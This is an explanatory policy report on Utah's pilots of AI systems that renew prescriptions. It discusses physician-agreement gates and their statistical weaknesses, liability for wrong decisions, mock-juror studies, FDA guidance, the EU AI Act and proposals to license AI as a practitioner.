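The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months after launch, reports that Doctronic graded the severity of the disagreements on a published scale and found none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, though the office considered the risk to typical users small. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

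All of these results came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state later began an independent review with ten volunteer clinicians, which Nonalgorithmic described in November as only now under way. Nonalgorithmic also summarises newer data obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI for safety reasons. The rate of these disagreements can't be calculated without the number of renewals reviewed. Thirteen would be about 2% of 600 renewals, but 0.8% of 1,600.

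Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in phase one seven months into the pilot. If only renewals the AI completed count towards the gate, at most two groups of medicines could have reached 250 by the end of September. The initial 12-month term ended in October. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in November, which suggests that the state extended the pilot.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

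On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued that every refill requires a doctor to reassess the patient, and that otherwise a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". It added that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and invited the board to help review the data.

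This is a reasonable answer to the demand for an immediate halt, provided the physicians' review was effective. But the board was mainly concerned about renewal without a doctor's reassessment, and phase one can't settle that because a doctor is still involved.

Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's full health record, which could supply missing information such as kidney tests, blood-pressure readings and a specialist's decision to stop a drug. The office acknowledged that such information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. It nevertheless recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and record the reason if they decline.

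The memo's best argument is that ordinary renewals are often made with little information too. Covering doctors approve them from a queue with limited review, and Utah pharmacists can issue an emergency refill without contacting the prescriber. A strict requirement would also exclude people with no regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

Another of the memo's arguments is weaker. The memo states that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it also proposes requiring a blood test for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list, and current laboratory values for three drugs that reduce clotting. The argument also relies on prior physician review, which the pilot is designed to phase out. The office has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, as the memo proposed, along with the sedative butalbital.

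In June the American College of Physicians (2026) objected that concordance alone does not establish safety. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the AI misses important problems, causes medication errors, wrongly approves or denies refills, or works less well for historically underserved patients. It opposes any move to autonomous renewals until such evidence exists.

Most of the evidence the college asks for could come from a silent trial or from test cases with known dangers, before the AI works without prior review. Supporters could reply that nobody can show how patients fare without prior review until the AI has worked that way. This is a good argument for a period in which physicians read every renewal soon after it goes out.

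### Legion Health's pass marks

Utah's second prescribing pilot has the numerical gates that Doctronic's agreement lacks. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, but not antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or any controlled substances. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI has to hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human.

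Physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and have to agree with the AI in more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and have to agree in more than 99%. Monthly reviews of random samples follow. The department's summary doesn't give the phase Legion has reached.

Agreement above 98% in 250 cases allows at most four disagreements, and agreement above 99% in 1,000 cases allows at most nine. A system can pass or fail by chance, so the next table shows how likely it is to pass each gate at a range of true disagreement rates.

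| True disagreement rate | Passes the 250-case gate | Passes the 1,000-case gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | under 1% |
| 4% | 3% | almost never |

Four disagreements in 250 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of almost 4%. The second gate is much stricter, but it comes after physicians no longer check prescriptions before patients receive them. A system with a 2% disagreement rate that passed the first gate would almost certainly fail the second, but by then about 20 patients would have received prescriptions that a physician would have stopped.

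A company that fails may also try again. With three independent attempts, a system with a 2% disagreement rate has an 82% chance of passing the first gate at least once. The rules therefore have to limit the number of attempts, or require a company to show that it has fixed a fault before it restarts the count.

Harmful errors are rarer than disagreements, so the same number of cases provides less evidence about them. If 1.2% of decisions were harmful, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none in 250. An error that occurs once in 2,000 cases has a 54% chance of never appearing in the 1,250 cases across both stages. If the software then handled 100,000 renewals a year, that error would affect about 50 patients annually.

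### Why agreement is not safety

A physician who agrees with the AI may be wrong in the same way. In the Doctronic results, physicians decided whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had collected. If that information doesn't show that the patient's kidneys are failing, the AI and the physician both approve the drug, and the case counts as a success. The slides for the medical board report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging evidence about the AI's judgement, but two physicians reading the same incomplete file can also agree on the wrong answer.

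High agreement is also easy to achieve when nearly every request is safe. If 2% of requests are unsafe, a program that approved every request would have a 44% chance of passing Legion's first gate, even if the reviewers made no mistakes.

Reviewers who see the AI's answer first make the problem worse. Suppose the AI approves 250 renewals, ten of which are unsafe.

| How the physician reviews | Unsafe renewals caught | Agreement | Passes a 98% gate? |
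|---|---|---|---|
| Decides before seeing the AI's answer | 8 | 96.8% | No |
| Sees the AI's answer first and anchors on it | 4 | 98.4% | Yes |
| Signs without reading | 0 | 100% | Yes |

If an AI is scored by how often reviewers agree with it, reviewers who miss its errors raise its score. This is a realistic worry because physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues missed two-thirds of faulty drafts. Such scoring also gives a company whose own physicians do the reviewing a reason not to encourage careful disagreement.

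A very high pass mark adds to this pressure. Doctronic's first reviewers queried 9% of recommended renewals. If Legion's reviewers were as cautious, its AI would have almost no chance of reaching 98% agreement, let alone 99%, however good it was. Legion could pass only if its reviewers were less cautious or had fewer reasons to query renewals. Its narrower list of drugs may give them fewer reasons, but the agreement rate can't show whether a pass was due to this or to less cautious reviewing.

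A low agreement rate is a clear warning, and reading the disputed cases is a quick way to find faults. However, a high rate does not prove that few patients will come to harm.

### The pilots added by October 2026

In October, Utah announced three more pilots that could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The next table includes the two earlier pilots.

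| Pilot | What the AI does | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews about 190 common drugs | Phase one, seven months after launch |
| Legion Health | Renews psychiatric drugs | Not given in the state's summary |
| Nolla Health | Starts and renews acne creams and gels | Launched in September, beginning with prior review |
| August AI | Renews routine prescriptions | Not begun by 8 October |
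| Expect Fitness | Designs pelvic floor exercise plans | Not begun by 8 October |

Nolla's AI chooses a first treatment, which is a different kind of task from continuing one. It works from photographs of the face and answers to structured questions, and can select only from approved treatments. It excludes people with severe acne, anyone under 18, and people who are pregnant or breastfeeding.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription. For the next 500, a physician reviews prescriptions daily after they go out, and after that reviews a weekly sample. The state's FAQ describes the stages somewhat differently, with two independent physicians approving each prescription in the first, weekly reviews in the second, and monthly samples of at least 10% in the third.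 Requiring two approvals is stricter than Doctronic's method, in which the second physician saw only disputed cases.

To advance, the AI needs at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", the conditions that should always block a prescription. If the first stage has only 100 patients, up to five disagreements would be acceptable, and a system with a true disagreement rate of 10% would pass about 6% of the time.

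The rule on hard stops addresses safety more directly, but its value depends on how many patients should have triggered one. Suppose ten of the 100 patients were pregnant or had another reason for exclusion, and the software blocked all ten. Software that generally misses 26% of such patients would still have a 5% chance of blocking all ten.

This thin evidence is easier to accept because Nolla's drugs are low-risk. The wrong acne cream will usually cause irritation at worst, although doctors avoid tretinoin, one of the approved treatments, in pregnancy.

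### When to go back a stage

A staged handover also needs rules for restoring physician review. In the newer pilots, a severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure must be reported to the state within 24 hours. Any of these events also pauses the AI's authority to act alone, and a physician again reviews every case. Doctronic's original agreement has no automatic return to full review, though the state or the company can end the pilot at any time.

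A hospital may not connect a severe event with the software, and a rule based on such events takes effect only after the first patient has been harmed. Earlier signs could include more pharmacists questioning renewals, or a monthly error rate in sampled cases above the gate's limit.

Some changes to a system should return it to an earlier stage even if nothing has gone wrong. After the early results, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. This may well help patients whose requests were escalated unnecessarily. But a lower threshold would probably also let through some requests that physicians had been right to stop, and the 250 reviewed cases would be evidence only about the system before the change.

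The health law scholar Michelle Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny the tool first received. Doctronic hopes to add new kinds of drugs, including some of the injectable medicines it left out at the start.

Sending every change back to the first stage would discourage companies from fixing faults. A proportionate rule would let a company correct a spelling mistake freely, but require it to rerun a fixed set of test cases after a routine update and restart prior review for a new model or a new class of drugs.

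Returning to an earlier stage also takes staff. A company that sends 3,000 renewals a month would need 100 hours of physician time to review them all at two minutes each. If it no longer had those physicians, it would have to rush the reviews or stop taking requests, and some patients would run out of tablets. The state could require each company to show, before it advances, that it can still staff the previous stage.

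### What a better gate would measure

A better gate would count unsafe approvals separately from needless escalations, and weight each by the harm it could do. The state already grades Doctronic's disagreements by risk, so this would mostly mean adding a pass mark. The pass mark could allow many needless escalations but very few approvals that might put a patient in hospital.

Physicians who don't work for the company would decide a random sample of cases before seeing the AI's answer. They would need each patient's full record, including blood tests, because without it they would miss the same problems the AI misses. For patients with no such record, the company could pay for a visit and a blood test.

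To test how the AI handles rare dangers, the state could submit 300 requests from invented patients, each with a reason to refuse, such as a new interacting drug or a symptom of bleeding. If the AI caught all 300, its true miss rate on dangers of that kind would probably be below 1%. It might take years to see 300 such patients in ordinary use. However, invented cases test only the dangers that somebody has thought of.

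The gate should also include ordinary renewals for comparison. The same independent physicians could audit renewals from Utah clinics without knowing which ones came from the AI. If 2% of the clinics' renewals were wrong and 1% of the AI's were, insisting on clinic review could leave patients worse off. The comparison would test the memo's claim that ordinary renewals also rest on limited information.

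During full retrospective review, the company would contact every patient after 30 days and ask about side effects, hospital visits and whether they were taking the drug. This is the only part that measures what happens to patients, and it would give the state the evidence of benefit it lacked in the spring.

A gate this thorough could take so long that no company ever passed it. The state would need about 3,000 renewals without a harmful error to show that such errors occur in fewer than one in 1,000. Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, so reaching 3,000 at that pace would take almost four years. Delay can also harm patients, since those who can't get a renewal may stop taking drugs they need.

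The state can reduce the delay by requiring less evidence for drugs where an error would do little harm. Doctronic's list includes both cetirizine, an allergy tablet, and apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding. A few hundred cases might be enough for cetirizine, while a physician continues to approve every apixaban renewal.

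## Who answers for a wrong decision

When software sends renewals without a doctor's approval, somebody still has to answer for those that harm patients. People use "responsibility" to mean three things. Doing the task means working out the decision. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and answer for it, for example to the patient or a licensing board. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm.

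The work behind a wrong decision and the accountability for it can fall on different parties. Suppose a practice's doctor signs a lisinopril renewal, and the patient then spends a week in hospital with high potassium. The software did most of the task by reading the record and recommending the renewal. The doctor is accountable for signing it. The lead doctor is accountable for the earlier decision to use software that couldn't see other hospitals' prescriptions.

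*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that to establish liability in both the United States and Germany, the patient generally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. A doctor who had no way of knowing about the spironolactone may not have breached any duty. The patient could then try to recover damages from the practice or the software company. If those claims fail too, the patient gets no compensation, although the doctor still owes them an explanation.

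### The argument from the final say

The usual argument for holding the clinician responsible is that whoever has the final say over a decision should answer for it, and the clinician has the final say. The arrangement is also practical, because the patient knows whom to ask and a licensing board knows whom to discipline.

*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes an October commentary by the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman. They argue that there is often no single correct treatment, because patients differ from the people in trials and want different things. Good doctors therefore sometimes depart from the textbook, and someone has to answer for that decision. They add that a clinician who will answer for the result, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system "with nothing to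 lose".

This argument is more convincing for a hard choice between treatments than for a queue of renewals. Parsons and Rodman themselves write that a clinician's ownership of a decision is real "only when the clinician still reasons about the decision". A doctor with 15 seconds to look for a problem barely reasons about it. A company can also lose money, customers and its permission to operate if a decision is wrong. The argument therefore shows that some person or organisation with something to lose has to answer for the decision, but it does not by itself show that this must be the doctor.

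The American Medical Association (AMA) takes a similar view in its August framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), which holds that technology alone cannot provide accountability. The framework lists five lasting responsibilities for physicians: human connection, clinical judgement, leading changes in practice, stewardship of technology and advancing the profession. The AMA also wants physicians to help decide where human oversight is essential, and to keep the independent expertise that oversight requires. It reports that its delegates adopted a policy in June that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker.

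Under the framework, authority should therefore go with accountability, which is fair. But the framework doesn't address who should pay when a physician misses an AI's error. The more firmly physicians insist on the final say, the harder they will find it to argue that somebody else should pay.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the clinician really has the final say, because a doctor can sign a renewal without the knowledge or time needed to refuse it. The next table lists some ways that review of the lisinopril renewal could fail and who had control in each case.

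| Why the doctor didn't stop the renewal | Did the doctor have real control? | Who was best placed to prevent the error |
|---|---|---|
| The cardiologist's letter was on the first page, and the doctor ignored it | Yes | The doctor |
| The letter was forty pages down, and the practice allowed one minute per renewal | Very little | The practice, by allowing more time |
| The letter was at another hospital | Only by phoning the patient | The practice or the software company, by importing outside prescriptions |
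| The software sent the order overnight, and the doctor signed it off the next day | No | Whoever let the software send orders without approval |

The practice's log would show the doctor's signature in every case, but the argument fits only the first case well. Doctors have some say over their working conditions, and one who agrees to sign 180 renewals in three hours shares the blame for any errors that result. But an employed doctor may not be able to refuse.

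### Blame without control

If the doctor is held responsible in all four cases, they take the blame for errors that others were better placed to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash.

The doctor's exposure can be large. In the earlier example, the doctor who reviews 90 renewals a day misses 2.7 errors a day, or about 594 wrong renewals under the doctor's name over 220 working days. If one in a hundred did serious harm, the doctor would face about six such cases a year, and the number would depend largely on the workload the practice had set.

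Traditional legal doctrine places liability on clinicians, according to the review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*. In 2020, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable. Radiologists disagree about who will be responsible. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI's bad outcome, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

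The law requires doctors to take reasonable care, not to be perfect, so in principle it protects a careful doctor who makes a wrong decision. But whoever judges the doctor already knows how the case ended. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an image, it is hard to persuade jurors to excuse the radiologist who missed it. Some hospitals permanently store an AI's marks with the image, so a jury could see that the software had marked the spot the radiologist dismissed.

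Sharing liability would tie what each party pays more closely to how much control it had. In the second case in the table, a court could make the practice pay most of the damages because it set the pace. But if nobody can see how the AI reached its answer, the patient may struggle to prove what caused the error, while the doctor, the practice and the developer blame one another. A rule could spare the patient this dispute by letting them recover the full amount from any party at fault, which would then have to settle the shares with the others.

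If developers are liable, the party that pays can often correct a fault for every patient at once. But developer liability would be unfair if the medical practice caused the error by failing to connect the software to the records it needed. A product may also have several developers. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes products that combine one company's base model, another company's fine-tuning and third-party plug-ins.

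Another reply is to insure the AI. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Insurance can provide money for an injured patient, but an insurer doesn't explain the decision, so someone else still has to be accountable.

The right premium is also hard to estimate. Suppose an average successful claim costs $100,000. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal. If more than one renewal in 25,000 led to a successful claim, claims would cost more than the fees bring in. The 1,250 cases that physicians review in the pilot's first two phases are far too few to detect an error that rare.

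Liability could instead depend on how much authority the AI has been given. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) propose licensing AI much as states license clinicians. As Medical Dialogues describes their model, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for restricted or high-risk functions, and developers would be liable for lower-risk functions that the AI performs with some autonomy.

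This answers the objection well, because doctors would not be liable for decisions they no longer make. But it gives a company a reason to keep a doctor's signature as a formality, since the signature would move the liability to the doctor. Courts would therefore have to ask whether the doctor had really reviewed the decision. Utah's draft law on clinical AI could help because, according to Nonalgorithmic, it names five things that do not count as meaningful review.

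### How mock jurors judge disagreement with AI

Few malpractice cases about AI have reached court, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 adults judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one of the two cases, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

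| What the jurors learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | About 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and jurors knew how often its "clear" results were wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time. The gap between the first two results could be due to chance, but the AI's correct finding clearly counted against the radiologist. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, calls this an "AI penalty". He suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and that learning its error rates makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it.

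The penalty gives radiologists a reason to agree with the software even when they think it is wrong. Suppose a radiologist sees no bleed on 100 scans that the AI has flagged, and is right about 90 of them. Dismissing all 100 flags means missing ten bleeds, and in each resulting lawsuit about three jurors in four might side with the patient. Ordering another test for all 100 avoids those lawsuits, but 90 patients have a test they didn't need. Any of them who are having a stroke may also wait longer for a clot-dissolving drug, and the delay can destroy brain tissue.

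Grayson Baird, a co-author, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that such biases discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI. Baird said this leads to anxiety and extra tests for patients and makes health care more expensive for everyone.

In March 2026 the same group reported that the order of work also matters to jurors. In the study, 282 people judged a radiologist who dismissed an AI's correct flag. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 74.7% sided with the patient. When the radiologist had also read it beforehand without AI, 52.9% did, close to the share when no AI was involved, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

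Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result may therefore protect the radiologist legally without protecting the patient. In the heart-sound experiment, participants who answered first were no better at rejecting a failing AI's advice. The jurors seem to have rewarded visible effort, which is reasonable evidence of care, but the patient in the story suffered the same brain damage either way. The juror study didn't test whether a first reading helps the radiologist's defence when the AI also misses the bleed.

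Tacconelli and colleagues had participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after a doctor chose either the standard chemotherapy dose or a nonstandard one. An AI had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor either followed or rejected its advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

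| Dose the doctor gave | US public | German physicians | German public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

All three groups rated the same dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, although some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The US public rated either dose 0.42 points higher when the AI supported it. The physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, and expertise may not remove the effect.

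Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. Their results replicate those of a US experiment with 2,000 adults (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*). But the same results suggest that the law may discourage doctors from overriding AI. This could happen even when the AI is wrong, because doctors must decide whether to override it before they know who is right.

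None of these people sat on a real jury. They heard no lawyers, did not deliberate, and knew from the start that the patient had come to harm. In the chemotherapy study, the average ratings were all above the midpoint, so participants saw even the doctors who rejected the AI's advice as fairly reasonable. The experiments measured how people judge clinicians, not whether clinicians change their decisions as a result. The only evidence that they do is indirect, such as experts saying that agreeing with an AI feels safer.

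### When US decision support escapes device regulation

US federal law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, explains how it interprets the exemption. The guidance isn't binding, but it tells companies where the agency intends to focus. To be exempt, software has to meet four criteria:

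1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals such as a heart tracing, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

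Software that marks mammograms fails the first criterion. The practice's renewal software could meet the first two, because it reads single laboratory results and lists of medicines. Whether it meets the third is less clear, because the FDA expects exempt software to offer options rather than a specific directive. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate, the agency does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that meets the other criteria.

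For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends explaining in plain language how the developer built and tested the software, and telling the clinician which information is missing. Knowing what was missing could have saved the lisinopril patient, because a line on the screen reading "prescriptions from other hospitals not available" would have given the doctor a reason to phone.

Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. A program that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours therefore remains a regulated device, while one that estimates longer-term risk from the same information may avoid regulation. The National Law Review warns that "time-critical" could describe many health care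 settings.

Like the argument from the final say, the exemption depends on the clinician having real control. The FDA therefore asks that clinicians have enough information and time. But it judges software by its intended use, and a practice that allows one minute per renewal can make independent review impossible without changing the software. The exemption also settles only whether the FDA regulates the product, not who pays when a patient is harmed.

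### State law and the Utah pilots

Software that gives recommendations to patients rather than professionals counts as a device under the guidance. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that, technically, neither state nor federal law allows AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

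Elsewhere, the main state rule requiring a clinician's decision is the general one that only licensed people may practise medicine. Some states have added rules about AI. An Illinois law cited in AJMC (2026) prohibited AI therapy in August 2025. It reserves therapeutic decisions for licensed professionals but lets them use AI for administrative support. California requires a licensed clinician to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. Texas lets clinicians use AI in diagnosis if they review the records it creates, though a rule requiring review still leaves open how thorough the review must be.

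In Utah, the doctor who signs a prescription would normally answer for it. The legal scholar Michelle Mello told Marketplace that it is unclear whether the company behind an AI will have the same responsibility. Courts haven't settled the question, Mello said, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". The question will matter more as the pilots move from prior review to sampling, because more renewals will go out without a doctor's approval.

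In March, Mello called the Doctronic pilot worth serious consideration but warned that the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Utah has since listed changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among its improvements to the pilot.

Utah's waiver covers the state's own enforcement of licensing rules. For Legion Health's psychiatric renewals, the Utah Department of Commerce states that the agreement doesn't change liability and that injured patients keep their legal remedies. This protection is important, but it doesn't guarantee compensation, because a court would still have to decide what reasonable care means for software. The court might compare the AI with a careful doctor, or ask whether the company tested and monitored it properly, and the result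 could depend on which test it used.

The draft law would settle part of the question of who is responsible. Nonalgorithmic reports that it would hold the company responsible as a provider and offer no protection from malpractice claims. The state intends the draft for the 2027 legislative session and describes it as "not set in stone", so for now the question is still for the courts to decide.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

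The European Union has written human oversight into law, but the duties do not yet apply to medical AI. Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override their outputs, and stop them. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

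The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that most AI medical devices will count as high-risk because EU device law already requires an outside body to assess them. The exceptions are mainly low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves.

An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new start dates as 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The amendment also weakened a separate duty on training, so organisations now have to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

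The rules could change again before 2028. The European Commission can limit AI Act requirements that duplicate medical device law, and in December 2025 it proposed applying the Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

The duty on awareness of automation bias has the weakest evidence of these duties. The physicians in the Pakistani trials had all taken a course on AI, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. The requirement for competence and authority comes closer to what reviewers need, although a hospital could formally meet it while giving its staff too little time. A hospital that complies fully may still face claims from injured patients, which courts would decide under national liability law.

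### Licensing AI as a practitioner

Bressman and colleagues propose replacing much of this patchwork with a licence. As CHLPI, Harvard's health law and policy centre, describes it, a developer would license its base model, and the licensing authority would set the model's scope of practice. The AI would have to reach minimum scores in the areas within that scope, work under supervision in an accredited clinic, and then undergo measures such as regular retesting. Ideally, a new federal board would run the system, according to Penn LDI.

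Licensing is attractive mainly because a licence can cover a system with many abilities, whereas the FDA has mostly cleared AI tools for narrow tasks. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent* reports that Bergman, Emanuel and Wachter endorse licensing, particularly for AI that sets its own goals and acts without human supervision. Owens reports that an FDA discussion paper in August also considered assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed. A bill before Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would go further and let AI prescribe without human sign-off.

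Utah has asked its medical board to help evaluate four long-term models. Under collaborative practice, a physician would oversee the AI and would probably answer for at least some of its errors. Under physician licensure, the AI would undergo training evaluated by the FDA and a supervised residency, and would be subject to continuing enforcement by the state's licensing division. The other two models, a clinical trial framework and oversight throughout the AI's life, would produce evidence about safety, but neither by itself determines who answers for a mistake.

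Licensing AI doesn't determine who answers for a wrong decision unless the law says who holds the licence. A journal editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, calls the licensing proposal a clever thought experiment but lists defining the responsible parties and finding regulators with enough expertise among its difficulties. Unlike a doctor, who has a career to lose and can pay damages through an insurer, software has neither a career nor money, so the licence would have to bind a company that has something to lose.

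Discipline would also work differently. When a board suspends a doctor, that doctor's patients need a new one, but suspending an AI that handles 3,000 renewals a month would affect all of its patients on the same day. A board might hesitate to suspend the AI unless enough doctors were ready to take over.

The American Medical Association wants to bar any AI tool from presenting itself as a licensed clinician, according to Medical Economics. Landi (2026) reports in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* that the Federation of State Medical Boards is pressing for tighter oversight of AI that diagnoses conditions or renews prescriptions. The federation's recommendations will have force only in states whose boards adopt them.
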